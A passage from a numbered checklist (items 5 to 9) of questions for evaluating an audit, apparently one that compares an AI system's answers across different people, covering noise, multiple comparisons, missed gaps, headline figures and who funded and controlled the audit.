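5. Is the gap larger than the difference between repeated answers to one person?
6. How many comparisons did the auditor make, and which of them did the auditor plan in advance?
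7. If the audit found no gap, how large a gap could it have missed?
8. Is the number in the headline an average or the most striking example?
9. Who paid for the audit, who chose the data, and could anyone have stopped its publication?
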